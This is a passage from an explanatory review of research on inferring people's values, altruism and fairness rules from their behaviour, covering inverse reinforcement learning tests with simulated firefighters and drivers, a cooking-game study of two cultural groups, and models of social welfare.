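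The prediction is perfect, but efficiency now counts 1.7 times as much as sustainability instead of twice as much. The highway is 0.8 better on sustainability and 0.3 worse on efficiency, so any weights that satisfy 0.8 × (sustainability weight) − 0.3 × (efficiency weight) = 0.2 predict the same behaviour. Determining the weights would take a second pair of routes with a different trade-off between time and fuel, not more observations of the same trips.

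### The firefighters

The simulated firefighters work in a burning high-rise and hold two values. Professionalism means following good firefighting practice. Proximity means saving as many lives as possible, whatever the danger. The building can be in any of 1,200 states, which differ in things like the intensity of the fire, the number of people present and the firefighter's health. The designers wrote a table of rewards that fixes how well each action serves each value. These are the rewards in a high fire, with people inside, when the firefighter has no equipment ready and knows little about the building:

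| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate people | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attack the fire aggressively | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Find out more about the fire and building | 1.0 | −0.5 |

If the two weights add up to 1 and only these immediate rewards count, evacuation is best for a firefighter who gives professionalism a weight below about 0.67. Containing the fire is best between about 0.67 and 0.78, and finding out more is best above that. The simulated firefighters instead try to maximise their total reward over 50 actions, and a reckless evacuation may leave them injured during that time.

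Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated firefighters with six different weightings and repeated each test ten times. Using the learned groundings, the program recovered every weight to within about 0.002. It also correctly predicted which trajectory the firefighter would prefer in more than 99 percent of 1,000 random pairs. Most of these trajectories were far from optimal, so the program's accuracy extended to options that the firefighters would seldom choose.

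The firefighters' conduct scores alone would have been a poor guide to their values. Those who gave professionalism no weight still averaged 4.3 points on it, compared with 4.9 for those who cared about nothing else, because much of what saves lives is also good professional practice. The program compared the firefighters' actions with what someone with other weights would have done in the same building, and so estimated the first group's weight for professionalism at 0.001.

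The conditions suited the method very well. The firefighters' choices are partly random, and the randomness follows the formula that the program assumes. The firefighters also face many different trade-offs between the two values, unlike a driver with only two routes.

### The drivers

The second test uses part of Shanghai's road network, divided into 714 stretches of road. The drivers hold three values: sustainability and efficiency, with the same groundings as in the two-route example, and comfort, which is lower on faster roads. Unlike the firefighters, they always take the best route for their weights. Here are five of the ten weightings, in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

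| True weights | Recovered weights | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.012, 0.011, 0.977 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.335, 0.351, 0.314 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row does not care about sustainability and cares twice as much about efficiency as about comfort. The program infers that this driver gives some weight to sustainability and almost equal weight to efficiency and comfort. But the inferred weights lead to the same routes, except where two routes are equally good.

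Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain the errors by the correlation between sustainability and efficiency. In their network, faster roads generally burn less fuel, so a route that is good for one value is usually good for the other. Long detours also score worse on every value. In the extreme case, where every road has the same score for fuel and for time, a driver with weights of 0.7 for sustainability and 0.1 for efficiency would give each road 0.8 times that score. A driver with the two weights swapped would do the same, so no record of their trips could distinguish them.

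Shanghai drivers with different value weights can have almost the same average fuel and time scores. Those who weight all three values equally (last row) average −6.796 for fuel, and those who ignore sustainability (second row) average −6.798. Their average time scores are the same to three decimals. The drivers' consistency probably makes their weights even harder to recover, since a driver who always takes the best route reveals only a range of weights for which that route is best.

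The weights in the second row give the wrong ranking for about one in twenty random pairs of routes, and the driver would never take most of these routes. An observer could therefore learn more by asking the driver to compare some poor routes than by watching another hundred trips.

An earlier method, *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022), learned weights by asking questions. It first uses IRL on several experts' demonstrations to get a reward function for each expert. It then shows someone pairs of trajectories, asks which is better, and updates the probabilities of different weights by Bayes' rule, as the observer of the care worker did. It selects pairs for which either answer would rule out many possible weights. In one simulation, six people are lost in a small grid that also contains a fire extinguisher. The simulated judge always preferred the trajectory that saved more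 people and used time spent fighting the fire only to break ties. After 10 answers the program consistently saved everyone, and after 25 it closely matched the judge's preferred balance.

Peschl and colleagues assign weights to experts rather than to named values, so their result might be "70 percent like the person who helps, 30 percent like the person who cleans". Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assign weights to named values. They also use the two kinds of evidence the other way round, learning what the values mean from comparisons and how much they weigh from behaviour. Adding a few comparisons to the second stage, where the weights are learned, seems a natural remedy for correlated values.

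### How much a simulation can establish

Both tests gave the program better information than any observer of real people would have. The algorithm is meant to count visits in a set of recorded trajectories, but the researchers calculated the visit counts from the policy they had programmed, which amounts to watching each person for an unlimited time. The firefighters' world has 1,200 states and 7 actions, which makes 8,400 combinations, and one trajectory of 50 actions can include at most 50 of them. The results therefore don't show how many shifts an observer would have to watch.

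The simulated people obey the model by construction, so their choices depend only on the weights they give to the values on the program's list. The firefighter test shows that the algorithm can find such weights where they exist, and a method that failed this test would be unlikely to work on real people. But the test is not evidence that people have such weights. The failure with the drivers is more likely to carry over to real people, because anyone observing them would also face correlated values, along with several other problems.

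Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results generalise to real data. They conjecture that suitable data would be fairly easy to obtain by observing the optimal behaviour of people guided by their values. Behaviour is easy to record, but the observer would still have to know that it was optimal and that those values guided it.

### Four assumptions about people

The method assumes that everyone in the domain means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is reasonable in fields such as medicine, but doubtful in multicultural societies. They mention that fairness can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. In the road network, comfort means slower roads. A real driver who takes wide, fast roads because she finds them more relaxing than streets full of parked cars would seem to care little about comfort, when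 she actually defines it differently from the researchers.

Second, a trajectory's score for a value is the sum of the scores of its steps. This works well for fuel and time but less well for promises. Whether an action on Tuesday keeps a promise depends on what the person said on Monday, and the program can account for this only if the description of Tuesday's state includes it.

The third assumption is that people combine values as a weighted sum, with no negative weights. This means a large enough gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another. The assumption is false for someone who refuses on principle to trade lives against procedure, though in a small world a very large weight can imitate that refusal, as it did for the judge who always put saving people first. The assumption also rules out some sensible compromises. Suppose three routes score (0, −10), (−10, 0) and (−6,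 −6) on two values. Many people would take the third to avoid doing terribly on either value. But with weights of one half each, the third route totals −6 and the others total −5, and with unequal weights one of the others beats it by even more. No weights make the third route best, so the method can't describe someone who takes it.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that weighted sums are restrictive, but keep them partly because people can understand the result. They suggest letting the weights vary with context. For example, a driver might generally prefer efficiency but prioritize sustainability in densely populated areas.

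The final assumption is that people choose rationally based on their values, and that anything else, such as personal needs and goals, only breaks ties. The care worker who stays near her father would violate this, unless the list of values included loyalty to him. So would anyone who hasn't yet learned how to act on their values. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call IRL's assumption of near-optimal behaviour a big limitation for such cases. They model a person who chooses badly at first and improves, and they prove that the accuracy of an observer's inference about the person's reward function can be guaranteed in some settings but not in others. For example, a new firefighter who rushes into a severe fire without equipment may care a great deal about professionalism but not yet know what it requires. An observer who assumes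 she is an expert will infer that she gives it little weight.

### Conduct that follows a norm

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) argues that ordinary reward functions cannot represent some norm-following conduct. In its example, a robot looks after a sick person and should give care only if the person wants it. The person occasionally signals consent or withdraws it, and each signal applies until the next one. At each step, the robot's state records whether it has just given care and whether the person is signalling now, but not what the last signal was.

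On about four steps in five the person gives no signal. The state is then the same whether the person last said yes or no, so any reward function based on the state must favour the same action in both cases. Kasenberg and colleagues programmed a demonstrator to follow the norm perfectly and applied IRL to 30 trajectories of 30 steps each. In all 500 trials, the resulting policy chose the wrong action on 30 to 70 percent of steps, compared with about 50 percent for tossing a coin.

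Kasenberg and colleagues agree that adding the last signal to the state would work here. They object that designers would need to know in advance which parts of the past matter, and someone who knows that nearly knows the norm already. Including the entire past would not work, because no situation would ever occur twice and the observer could not learn from repetition. They propose inferring the norm itself, as a sentence in a logic that can express "from now until consent is withdrawn". Their program can in principle find such a sentence, but they admit that the search is slow. In the consent example, they show that IRL fails but do not show that their own method succeeds.

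Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have two replies to objections of this kind. The first is that their model of the environment can include the effects of norms, so that breaking a rule leads to different states depending on whether somebody detects and punishes it. This covers people who obey to avoid punishment, but not those who keep a rule when nobody is looking. The second is that the model only has to represent the outcomes of people's deliberation precisely enough, not how they reason, even if they follow duties instead of weighing consequences. They present this as a hypothesis and plan to test it on real decisions.

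The second reply is reasonable for many purposes, such as recommending routes, but it does not address the consent example, where the model got both the outcomes and the reasoning wrong. Even a model that gets the outcomes right may not reveal the value a person holds. For example, if one firefighter waits for equipment because the rules require it and another waits because she has weighed the risks, they will behave identically until the rules change.

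### Groups with different values

Two further papers extend the method from one person to a whole society. They assume that people agree on what each value means but fall into groups that weight the values differently. The program alternates between assigning each person to the group whose weights best fit that person's choices and adjusting each group's weights to fit its members. It is designed to represent everyone well while keeping the groups distinct.

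*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) used the choices of real people. In a Swiss survey, 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two journeys that differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The travellers did not say what comfort meant to them, so the researchers counted a journey as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. Where these two conflicted, they left the comparison to the program.

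With all the Swiss travellers in one group, the best weights reproduced 80.7 percent of choices and gave 99 percent of the weight to comfort. The researchers had left comfort undefined in 28 percent of cases, and they suspect that the program settled those cases in whatever way best predicted the choices. "Comfort" may therefore partly mean "whatever these travellers preferred", so the result doesn't show that they are indifferent to price.

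Three groups reproduced 84.5 percent of choices:

| Main value | Travellers (average) | Weight on that value | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time efficiency | 88 | 0.70 | 79.7% |
| Cost efficiency | 38 | 0.89 | 81.6% |

The program had no data on why people were travelling, but the groups differed in their reasons. Business travellers made up 23 percent of the time group, compared with 9 percent of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16 percent of the cost group, compared with 8 percent of the sample. This suggests that the groups reflect something real, though not necessarily lasting differences in values. The same person might put time first when an employer pays for the ticket and look for a cheap fare on a personal trip.

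The researchers trained a similar network to predict choices without using values. It ignored the groundings and did considerably better, reproducing 96.4 percent of choices for the whole sample at once. They conclude that weighted sums of simple values do not fully explain what these travellers wanted. The comparison may overstate the value-free model's advantage, because no two travellers judged the same pair of journeys. A flexible network could therefore fit people with opposite tastes without having to predict different choices for the same pair. Still, the gap is large, and a researcher who wants to report people's values in a readable form has to accept a less accurate description of their choices.

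The train study also found a problem with learning the groundings first and the weights afterwards. Suppose a traveller prefers journey a to b and b to c. On one value a is best, then c, then b, and on another value the order is reversed. Scores of (1, 0) for a, (0, 1) for b and (0.3, 0.3) for c fit both orders, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 then explain her preferences. Scoring c at (0.3, 0.7) fits the orders equally well, but no weights can then explain her preferences, because preferring a to b requires the first weight to be larger than the second, and preferring b to c requires it to be smaller. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learned groundings and weights together. With a single group, this raised the share of choices reproduced from 75 to 80.7 percent. However, the choices now help determine what the values mean, so the weights are no longer an independent explanation of the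 choices.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) returned to simulated people to study groups that make sequences of choices. They used 15 firefighters with five different value weightings, and 28 drivers with 14 different weightings of achievement, safety and comfort. Each simulated person compares pairs of trajectories, indicating which one serves each value better and which they prefer overall. As the program learns, it generates new trajectories from its current policies for them to compare.

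The extra questions made the program's predictions more accurate. On comparisons it had not seen, it correctly predicted 96.8 percent of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8 percent of the drivers'. A version that asked no extra questions predicted 91.5 and 77.1 percent. The program sorted the firefighters into four or five groups, close to the five weightings the researchers had given them. It had more trouble learning the meaning of comfort, and agreed with the drivers about which of two trips was more comfortable only 75 percent of the time.

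In some runs, the program found two groups that disagreed about which trajectories were better but had the same best policy. The groups differed only in their answers about trajectories that neither would have chosen.

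## A cooking game: learning altruism from human players

Unlike the firefighters, whose weights were programmed, the players in *Culturally-attuned AI* were real people. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) applied inverse reinforcement learning to 300 people playing an online cooking game to test whether a program could learn how altruistic two cultural groups are. The program learned a difference between the groups, but the game doesn't show why players shared. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) worked on part of that problem in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, again with simulated players.

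Oliveira and colleagues call behaviour "altruistic" if it benefits others, even when it leaves the person doing it worse off. An observer can see whether someone behaves this way, but in everyday speech the word also implies a motive. We need to know that motive to say whether a generous player values altruism or only behaves altruistically.

### Two kitchens and a bridge

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which chefs prepare meals against the clock. Two chefs work side by side in separate kitchens. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, fills a bowl and carries it to a delivery counter. Each soup earns that chef 10 points, and a round lasts 60 seconds. The chef on the right has to walk much further to fetch onions. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on the "cooperation bridge", a square between the kitchens, but this earns no points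 and takes time away from cooking.

Each participant played on the left in Rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in Round 2. The other chef was always a bot, but participants did not know this. When the bot was on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed, and an exclamation mark appeared there. In Round 2, a random half of the participants played with a bot that left onions for them, and the others played with one that never did.

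All the participants lived in the United States; 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. The researchers expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier studies describe Latino Americans as putting more weight on the welfare of the group. In Round 1 they did, sharing an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, compared with 0.14 for White participants.

*Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, the preprint by Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023), reports the same averages and two figures that the journal article leaves out. The first is Cohen's d, the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread within the groups, which was 0.40. If sharing followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen Latino participant would share more than a randomly chosen White one about 61 percent of the time. The second is that gender, age, race and political orientation together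 explained only 8 percent of the variation in sharing, so knowing all four would be little help in predicting how generous a particular player was.

Men shared more than women, and this effect was twice as large as the one between the cultural groups. Women made up 78 percent of the White participants but only 52 percent of the Latino ones, so gender probably accounts for part of the gap. The researchers report that the Latino group still shared significantly more after adjustment for gender, age and politics. But they trained their programs on the groups without this adjustment, so what the programs learned about Latino players also reflects the higher proportion of men.

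The measure is a little awkward because it depends on how well people cook. A player who shares one onion scores 0.5 if they deliver two soups, but only 0.2 if they deliver five. A clumsy player can therefore look more generous than a skilled one who shared just as much.

### From onions to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues trained only on what players did in Round 1 after picking up an onion. Each trajectory starts with the onion in the player's hands and ends when the player drops it in the pot or on the bridge. Of the 2,958 trajectories, 476 ended at the bridge. They trained one reward function on the Latino players' trajectories and one on the White players'. For comparison, they trained a "fully altruistic" one on sharing alone and a "non-altruistic" one on cooking alone.

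The reward function is a small neural network with one hidden layer. It takes 18 numbers describing the situation and returns a single reward. Some of the numbers describe the player's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove, the direction the player is facing, and whether the player is carrying an onion along the shortest path to the stove. Others show whether there are onions in the pot or on the bridge and whether either chef is holding an onion. Training uses the same maximum entropy method as the firefighter study.

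Oliveira and colleagues chose these 18 numbers by hand, and the choice limits what the program can learn. For example, none of the numbers records whether the other chef has just called for help, so the reward function can't represent a player who gives an onion only when asked.

Unlike the firefighter program, this network has no list of values to weigh, so Oliveira and colleagues had to work out afterwards how altruistic each reward function was. They defined a sharing ratio:

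sharing ratio = average reward per step when taking an onion to the bridge ÷ average reward per step when taking one to the pot

They first rescaled the rewards to run from 0 to 1. If the steps to the bridge average 0.4 and the steps to the pot average 0.8, the ratio is 0.5. The journal article shows the results as bars, and the preprint gives the numbers:

| Program trained on | Sharing ratio |
|---|---|
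| Cooking only ("non-altruistic") | 0.43 |
| White participants | 0.45 |
| Latino participants | 0.65 |
| Sharing only ("fully altruistic") | 0.78 |

The ratio is useful only for comparing programs, and a ratio of 0.65 does not mean that the program shares 65 percent of its onions. Both trips involve carrying an onion away from the store, and every program gives some reward for that. So even the program trained only on sharing has a ratio below 1, and the one trained only on cooking has a ratio far above 0.

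The comparison seems to exaggerate the difference between the groups. White participants shared more than half as many onions per soup as Latino participants did, but the program trained on them is only 0.02 above the one that learned from cooking alone, while the program trained on Latino participants is 0.22 above it. The rewards for single features also differ more than the players' behaviour did. With the reward for onions in one's own pot set at 1, the reward for the other chef having an onion is 0.27 in the Latino-trained program and 0.08 in the White-trained one, more than a threefold difference, although the players' own sharing differed by a factor of 1.7. The researchers give no margins of error for the ratios or the rewards, so it is hard to say how much either would change with another 300 players.

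### New kitchens and a donation problem

A program that only copied people's moves would be lost in a kitchen with a different layout. A reward function can still be used there, because it says what is worth reaching and leaves the program to work out how. Oliveira and colleagues tested their reward functions in six new kitchens without further training. These are the sharing ratios from the preprint:

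| Kitchen | Steps needed to share, compared with cooking | Trained on White players | Trained on Latino players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Fewer | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Fewer | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Fewer | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Fewer | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | More | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 5 | About the same | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| 6 | More | 0.40 | 0.81 |

The Latino-trained program has the higher ratio in every kitchen. In kitchen 6, its ratio rises to 0.81, even though helping takes longer than cooking there. That is higher than the "fully altruistic" program's ratio in the original kitchen. The ratio averages the reward over steps, so a longer walk to the bridge does not by itself lower it. This is a drawback in a measure of altruism, because time is what the helper gives up.

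The journal article adds a harder test that doesn't involve cooking. A program starts with 5 units of money and a poorer neighbour starts with 2. On every step, each must spend 1 unit (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (0.2). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the program receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the neighbour receives 2. On each step, the program can keep its money or donate 1 unit. On average, it earns 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, so it barely breaks even. The neighbour earns only 0.25 per step and soon runs out of money without help.

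The researchers applied the kitchen rewards to money by treating onions in an agent's own pot as "I have the resource" and an onion in the other chef's hands as "the other agent has the resource". The program gets 1 for every step on which it has money, and loses 1 when its balance falls to zero. For every step on which the neighbour has money, it gets 0.27 if Latino players trained it and 0.08 if White players did.

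A step without money therefore leaves the program 2 points worse off, because it misses the reward and takes the penalty. If a donation would keep the neighbour solvent for one more step, the Latino-trained program gains by donating as long as this raises its own chance of a step without money by less than about 13.5 percent. For the White-trained program, the limit is 4 percent. In the simulations, the Latino-trained program did donate more often, and both programs tended to donate when they had plenty and the neighbour had run out.

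This result follows almost directly from the numbers that the researchers carried over. They decided by hand that an onion in the pot is like money in the bank, and a program that gets 0.27 for its neighbour's solvency will give more than one that gets 0.08. The test shows that a learned reward function can be used in a new problem, but not that people who share onions also give money. Oliveira and colleagues suggest having Latino and White participants play the donation game themselves, and say that the program would be "culturally misaligned" if the participants behaved differently from it. They also mention a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when it was framed in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

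### What the players may have had in mind

The program learns from all of a group's trajectories at once, so its reward function may not describe anyone in the group. For example, everybody in one group might share one onion in six, while in another group one player in six shares every onion and the rest share none. Both groups would reach the bridge and the pot equally often, so the program would learn the same reward function from each, and that function would describe nobody in the second group. Sharing also varied a lot among the real players, with a standard deviation larger than the average in both groups studied.

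The two groups are also a thin basis for conclusions about culture. The participants came from three recruitment websites and classified themselves, and "Latino" covered anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there. In a University of Washington statement, the senior researcher, Rajesh Rao, suggests that an AI company could use this approach to teach a model a specific culture's values before deploying it there. One minute of sharing onions is not enough evidence for that. His colleague Andrew Meltzoff is more modest, and describes the research as only an initial "proof of concept", according to Joseph (2025), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*

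Oliveira and colleagues did not ask the players what they valued or why they shared, and they list the lack of data on beliefs and intentions as a limitation. A player may have shared because they felt sorry for the other chef or thought the kitchens were unfair. The researchers think their reward functions may also capture this sense of fairness, but they cannot separate it from altruism.

Other players may have been bored and dropped an onion on the bridge to see what would happen. Doing so did not reduce their pay, because everyone received about $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered. Some may have taken the exclamation mark as an instruction, as it would be in many games. Others may have wanted to please the other player or the researchers.

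Players could also have understood the aim of the game differently. Joseph describes the two chefs as competing for points, while the journal article says the goal was to cook as many soups as possible. A player who thinks she is competing has an extra reason to keep her onions. If she keeps them, the program will treat her as less altruistic, though she may only be playing by the rules as she understands them.

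Some of these explanations would be easy to test. If players still left onions on a bridge that led nowhere, curiosity or boredom would be the likely reason. Removing the exclamation mark would show how many people were responding to it. Oliveira and colleagues suggest paying players for each soup, so that sharing would cost them money, and they accept that this might change the difference between the groups.

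Round 2 provides a little evidence about motives. Participants whom the bot had helped shared significantly more in Round 3 than in Round 1, while the others shared about as much as before. Both groups had just learned how tiresome the right-hand kitchen is, so knowing what the other chef goes through was not enough to make people share more. The helped players may have wanted to repay a kindness, or they may have concluded that sharing was normal in this game. Either way, a minute with a generous partner changed the value they displayed, but it probably didn't change their held values as quickly. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in Round 1.

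### Own rewards and concern for others

Villin and Dimitrakakis try to separate two explanations for sharing. A player may get something out of the act herself, or she may care how her partner does. They use a scale that the psychologist Jack Sawyer proposed in 1966, on which altruism is the weight people place on others' welfare relative to their own:

total reward = own reward + λ × (average of the other players' own rewards)

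Suppose that passing an onion costs a cook 2 points of her own reward and gains her partner 5.

| λ (lambda) | Attitude to the partner | Worth of passing the onion |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | The partner's gain counts as an equal loss | −2 − 5 = −7 |
| 0 | The partner's gain doesn't matter | −2 |
| 1 | The partner's gain counts as much as her own | −2 + 5 = 3 |

She will tend to pass the onion if λ is above 0.4. A cook with a λ of −1 would give up some of her own reward to make her partner lose more than she does. If everyone in the group has a λ of −1, the total rewards always add up to zero, as in chess, where one player's win is the other's loss.

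"Own reward" covers everything the player gets from the situation apart from the effect on others. It could include points, the pleasure of handing things over, relief from boredom or the satisfaction of following an instruction. Separating λ from own reward would therefore deal with several of the doubts about the onion players.

### Why one partner is not enough

Suppose an observer works out that passing an onion to Ben is worth 3 points more to Ana than keeping it, and that Ben gains 3 points from the onion. Then:

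own reward + 3λ = 3

Ana may simply enjoy passing onions, with an own reward of 3 and a λ of 0. Or she may get nothing out of it but care about Ben as much as about herself, with an own reward of 0 and a λ of 1. Mixtures of the two also fit her behaviour, and watching her work with Ben for longer would not show which explanation is right.

Now Ana works a shift with Carla, who gains only 1 point from an onion, and passing one to Carla turns out to be worth 2 points to Ana:

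own reward + λ = 2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2λ = 1, so Ana's λ is 0.5. Passing an onion is worth 1.5 points to her for its own sake.

Longer sequences of actions are harder to interpret because the observer also has to infer what Ben and Carla want, and their behaviour partly reflects how they feel about Ana. Ana's actions lead to different situations when she has a new partner, which can also expose the kind of hidden bonus that cancels out along a driver's route.

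Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if each player appears in two groups, and the groups behave differently enough, complete knowledge of the behaviour determines every player's λ exactly and every player's own reward up to a constant. A new partner who behaves just like the old one adds no information. The proof assumes that players make noisy-rational choices with a known β and are in equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own behaviour. The groups are easy to arrange. For example, three cooks who work in pairs make three pairs, and each cook appears in two of them.

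### Random games and a simulated kitchen

In practice β is unknown and people may not be in equilibrium, so the method that Villin and Dimitrakakis recommend first estimates from the recordings how each player tends to act in each group. It then searches for values of the players' own rewards and λs that would make those actions close to noisy-rational responses to what the others do.

They first tested it on randomly generated three-player games with 512 possible situations and λs between −5 and 5. Each game used three of four simulated players, so there were four possible groups. The program received 200 trajectories, either all from one group or spread over the four. Its error for λ was 0.352 with one group and 0.024 with four, on a scale where 1 is the expected error of a random guess. If a random guess means any number between −5 and 5, its estimates were typically off by about 2.4 with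 one group and 0.6 with four. Its error for the players' own rewards was seven times as large with one group as with four.

A second method, which does assume equilibrium, had an error of 0.059 with one group and 0.040 with four, so a single group can sometimes work in practice. But this method was less reliable in four-player games, and it needed too much computing power for the kitchen test.

The kitchen is another version of Overcooked, with three simulated chefs who work in pairs. The first chef wants to deliver soups, the third wants to cook them, and the second wants to do both. Their λs lie between −0.25 (slightly spiteful) and 0 (selfish), and a spiteful chef may block the pot. After learning from 1,000 trajectories, the program replaced one chef in the first pair. Villin and Dimitrakakis could then set the program's λ anywhere from −8 to 8 and compare how the remaining chef fared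 with it and with a partner that knew everyone's true rewards.

| Learned from | Error in λ | Error in own rewards | Error in how well the remaining chef fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| One pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| One pair, earlier method | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With all three pairs, the program was almost as helpful or as harmful as its λ specified, although it had never seen a chef with a positive λ. With the earlier method, MAMQL, raising the program's λ did not make the other chef better off and sometimes made her worse off, because a program that is wrong about what its partner wants will try to give her something else.

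The error of 0.008 for λ may be larger than it looks. If a random guess is again any number between −5 and 5, the error means a typical miss of about 0.26, as wide as the whole range of the chefs' true λs. The program would then have trouble telling a slightly spiteful chef from a selfish one. This would hardly affect its performance as a partner, because the researchers replaced the inferred λ with one of their own, but it would matter a lot to anyone who wanted to know what the chefs were like. In further tests, reported in the 2025 version of the paper, Villin and Dimitrakakis found that estimates of altruism depended more on the method's settings than estimates of the players' own rewards did. Both were hard to get right when the players acted almost at random or almost without error.

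### What the players have to know

These results all assume that the players know each other's own rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who know each other, and they need it because behaviour would otherwise change as the players learned more. But people often help in ways that the other person doesn't want. Suppose Ana keeps leaving onions for a partner who would much rather have tomatoes. She means well, but a program that assumes she knows about the tomatoes will infer that she likes passing onions and has little concern for him. In Oliveira and colleagues' study, participants had one minute per round with a stranger, who was actually a bot with no preferences.

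The model also assumes that each person has the same λ towards everyone. Suppose Ana gets nothing out of passing onions, cares about her friend Ben as much as about herself, and does not care about Carla. Passing an onion is then worth 3 points to her with Ben and 0 with Carla. The two equations become own reward + 3λ = 3 and own reward + λ = 0, which give a λ of 1.5 and an own reward of −1.5. An observer would conclude that Ana is very altruistic but dislikes passing onions, when she is only being loyal to a friend. Observing her with a third partner might reveal the error, if no single λ fits all three.

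Like the simulated firefighters, these chefs are built to follow the model. Villin and Dimitrakakis say it is unclear whether their way of measuring mistakes captures human irrationality, and they have not tried the method on people.

Oliveira and colleagues' game could be adapted for such a trial. Each participant would play with several bots. Some bots would have their onion store far from the stove, and others would have it close by. Participants who gave equally to all the bots would probably be bored, curious or following what they took to be the rules. Those who gave more to the bots that gained more would get a positive λ.

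A positive λ could still reflect several motives. A player might favour the worse-off bot out of pity, out of a sense of duty, or to look kind to the researchers. In each case her sharing depends on how much the other chef gains, so her estimated λ would be the same. Here too, λ does not distinguish what Sen calls sympathy from commitment, and changing the partner will not solve this. Letting people play unobserved might reveal those who share for show, but the researchers would probably have to ask players whether they acted from pity or duty.

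## Dividing help and scarce goods: inferring a person's rule of fairness

A cook who cares about other people still has to decide whom to help when she can't help everyone. The formula for altruism that Villin and Dimitrakakis used averages the other players' rewards, so ten points for one partner and none for the other count the same as five points each, though many people would find the equal split fairer. Other researchers have tried to infer which rule of fairness a person follows, usually by fitting a few candidate rules to the person's choices.

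### Four rules that can disagree

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, compared four rules. Each one scores an option from numbers that say how much each person would enjoy it:

- **Total:** the sum of everyone's enjoyment (called maxsum).
- **Worst-off:** the enjoyment of the person who enjoys the option least (maximin).
- **Best-off:** the enjoyment of the person who enjoys it most (maximax).
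- **Equality:** each person's share of the total, multiplied together. The score is highest when the shares are equal.

In an invented example, a host can serve only one drink to three guests. The highest score in each column is in bold.

| Drink | Enjoyment of the three guests | Total | Worst-off | Best-off | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 4 | 4 | **0.037** |
| Juice | 5, 6, 8 | 19 | **5** | 8 | 0.035 |
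| Cider | 3, 9, 10 | **22** | 3 | 10 | 0.025 |
| Espresso | 2, 2, 14 | 18 | 2 | **14** | 0.010 |

Each rule picks a different drink. The equality rule picks tea, although every guest would enjoy the juice more.

The total and worst-off rules are also two ends of a scale. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, describe a family of rules with one adjustable number, p:

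score = (average of enjoyment^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the score is the ordinary average, which ranks options the same way the total does. As p falls, low values count for more, and in the limit only the worst-off person matters. A host who serves juice instead of cider must have a p below about −0.3. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that enough comparisons of this kind will identify a rule that predicts a decision maker's choices well, even if some answers are mistaken.

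### Drinks for two guests

Gates and colleagues asked people to imagine managing a hotel and choosing one drink for two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. Every participant worked through 20 tables and explained each choice. In four of the tables, all the drinks gave the same total enjoyment, and in four others, the guest who enjoyed the drink less would enjoy it by the same amount whichever drink was chosen. These tables helped to tell the rules apart.

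To fit the rules, the researchers divided each drink's score on a rule by the best score available in that table. They then used the noisy-rational choice model to find the weights, adding up to 1, that best explained each person's choices. The first experiment had 173 participants and five versions of the story. This table shows the percentage of people for whom each rule got the largest weight:

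| Version | People | Worst-off | Total | Best-off | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 36 | 83 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Robot manager | 35 | 63 | 17 | 14 | 6 |
| Robot, guests are friends | 35 | 83 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Robot, guests are strangers | 34 | 71 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Participant is one of the guests, but doesn't know which | 33 | 48 | 18 | 27 | 6 |

The worst-off rule ranked first in every version. In the first version, the average weights of half the participants predicted 72.9 percent of the other half's choices on new tables, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Each person's own weights did only slightly better, at 75.4 percent, even though the researchers had fitted them to the same choices they were then used to predict. Individual differences mattered more in the last version, where the average weights predicted 59.5 percent of choices and each person's own weights predicted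 78.2 percent.

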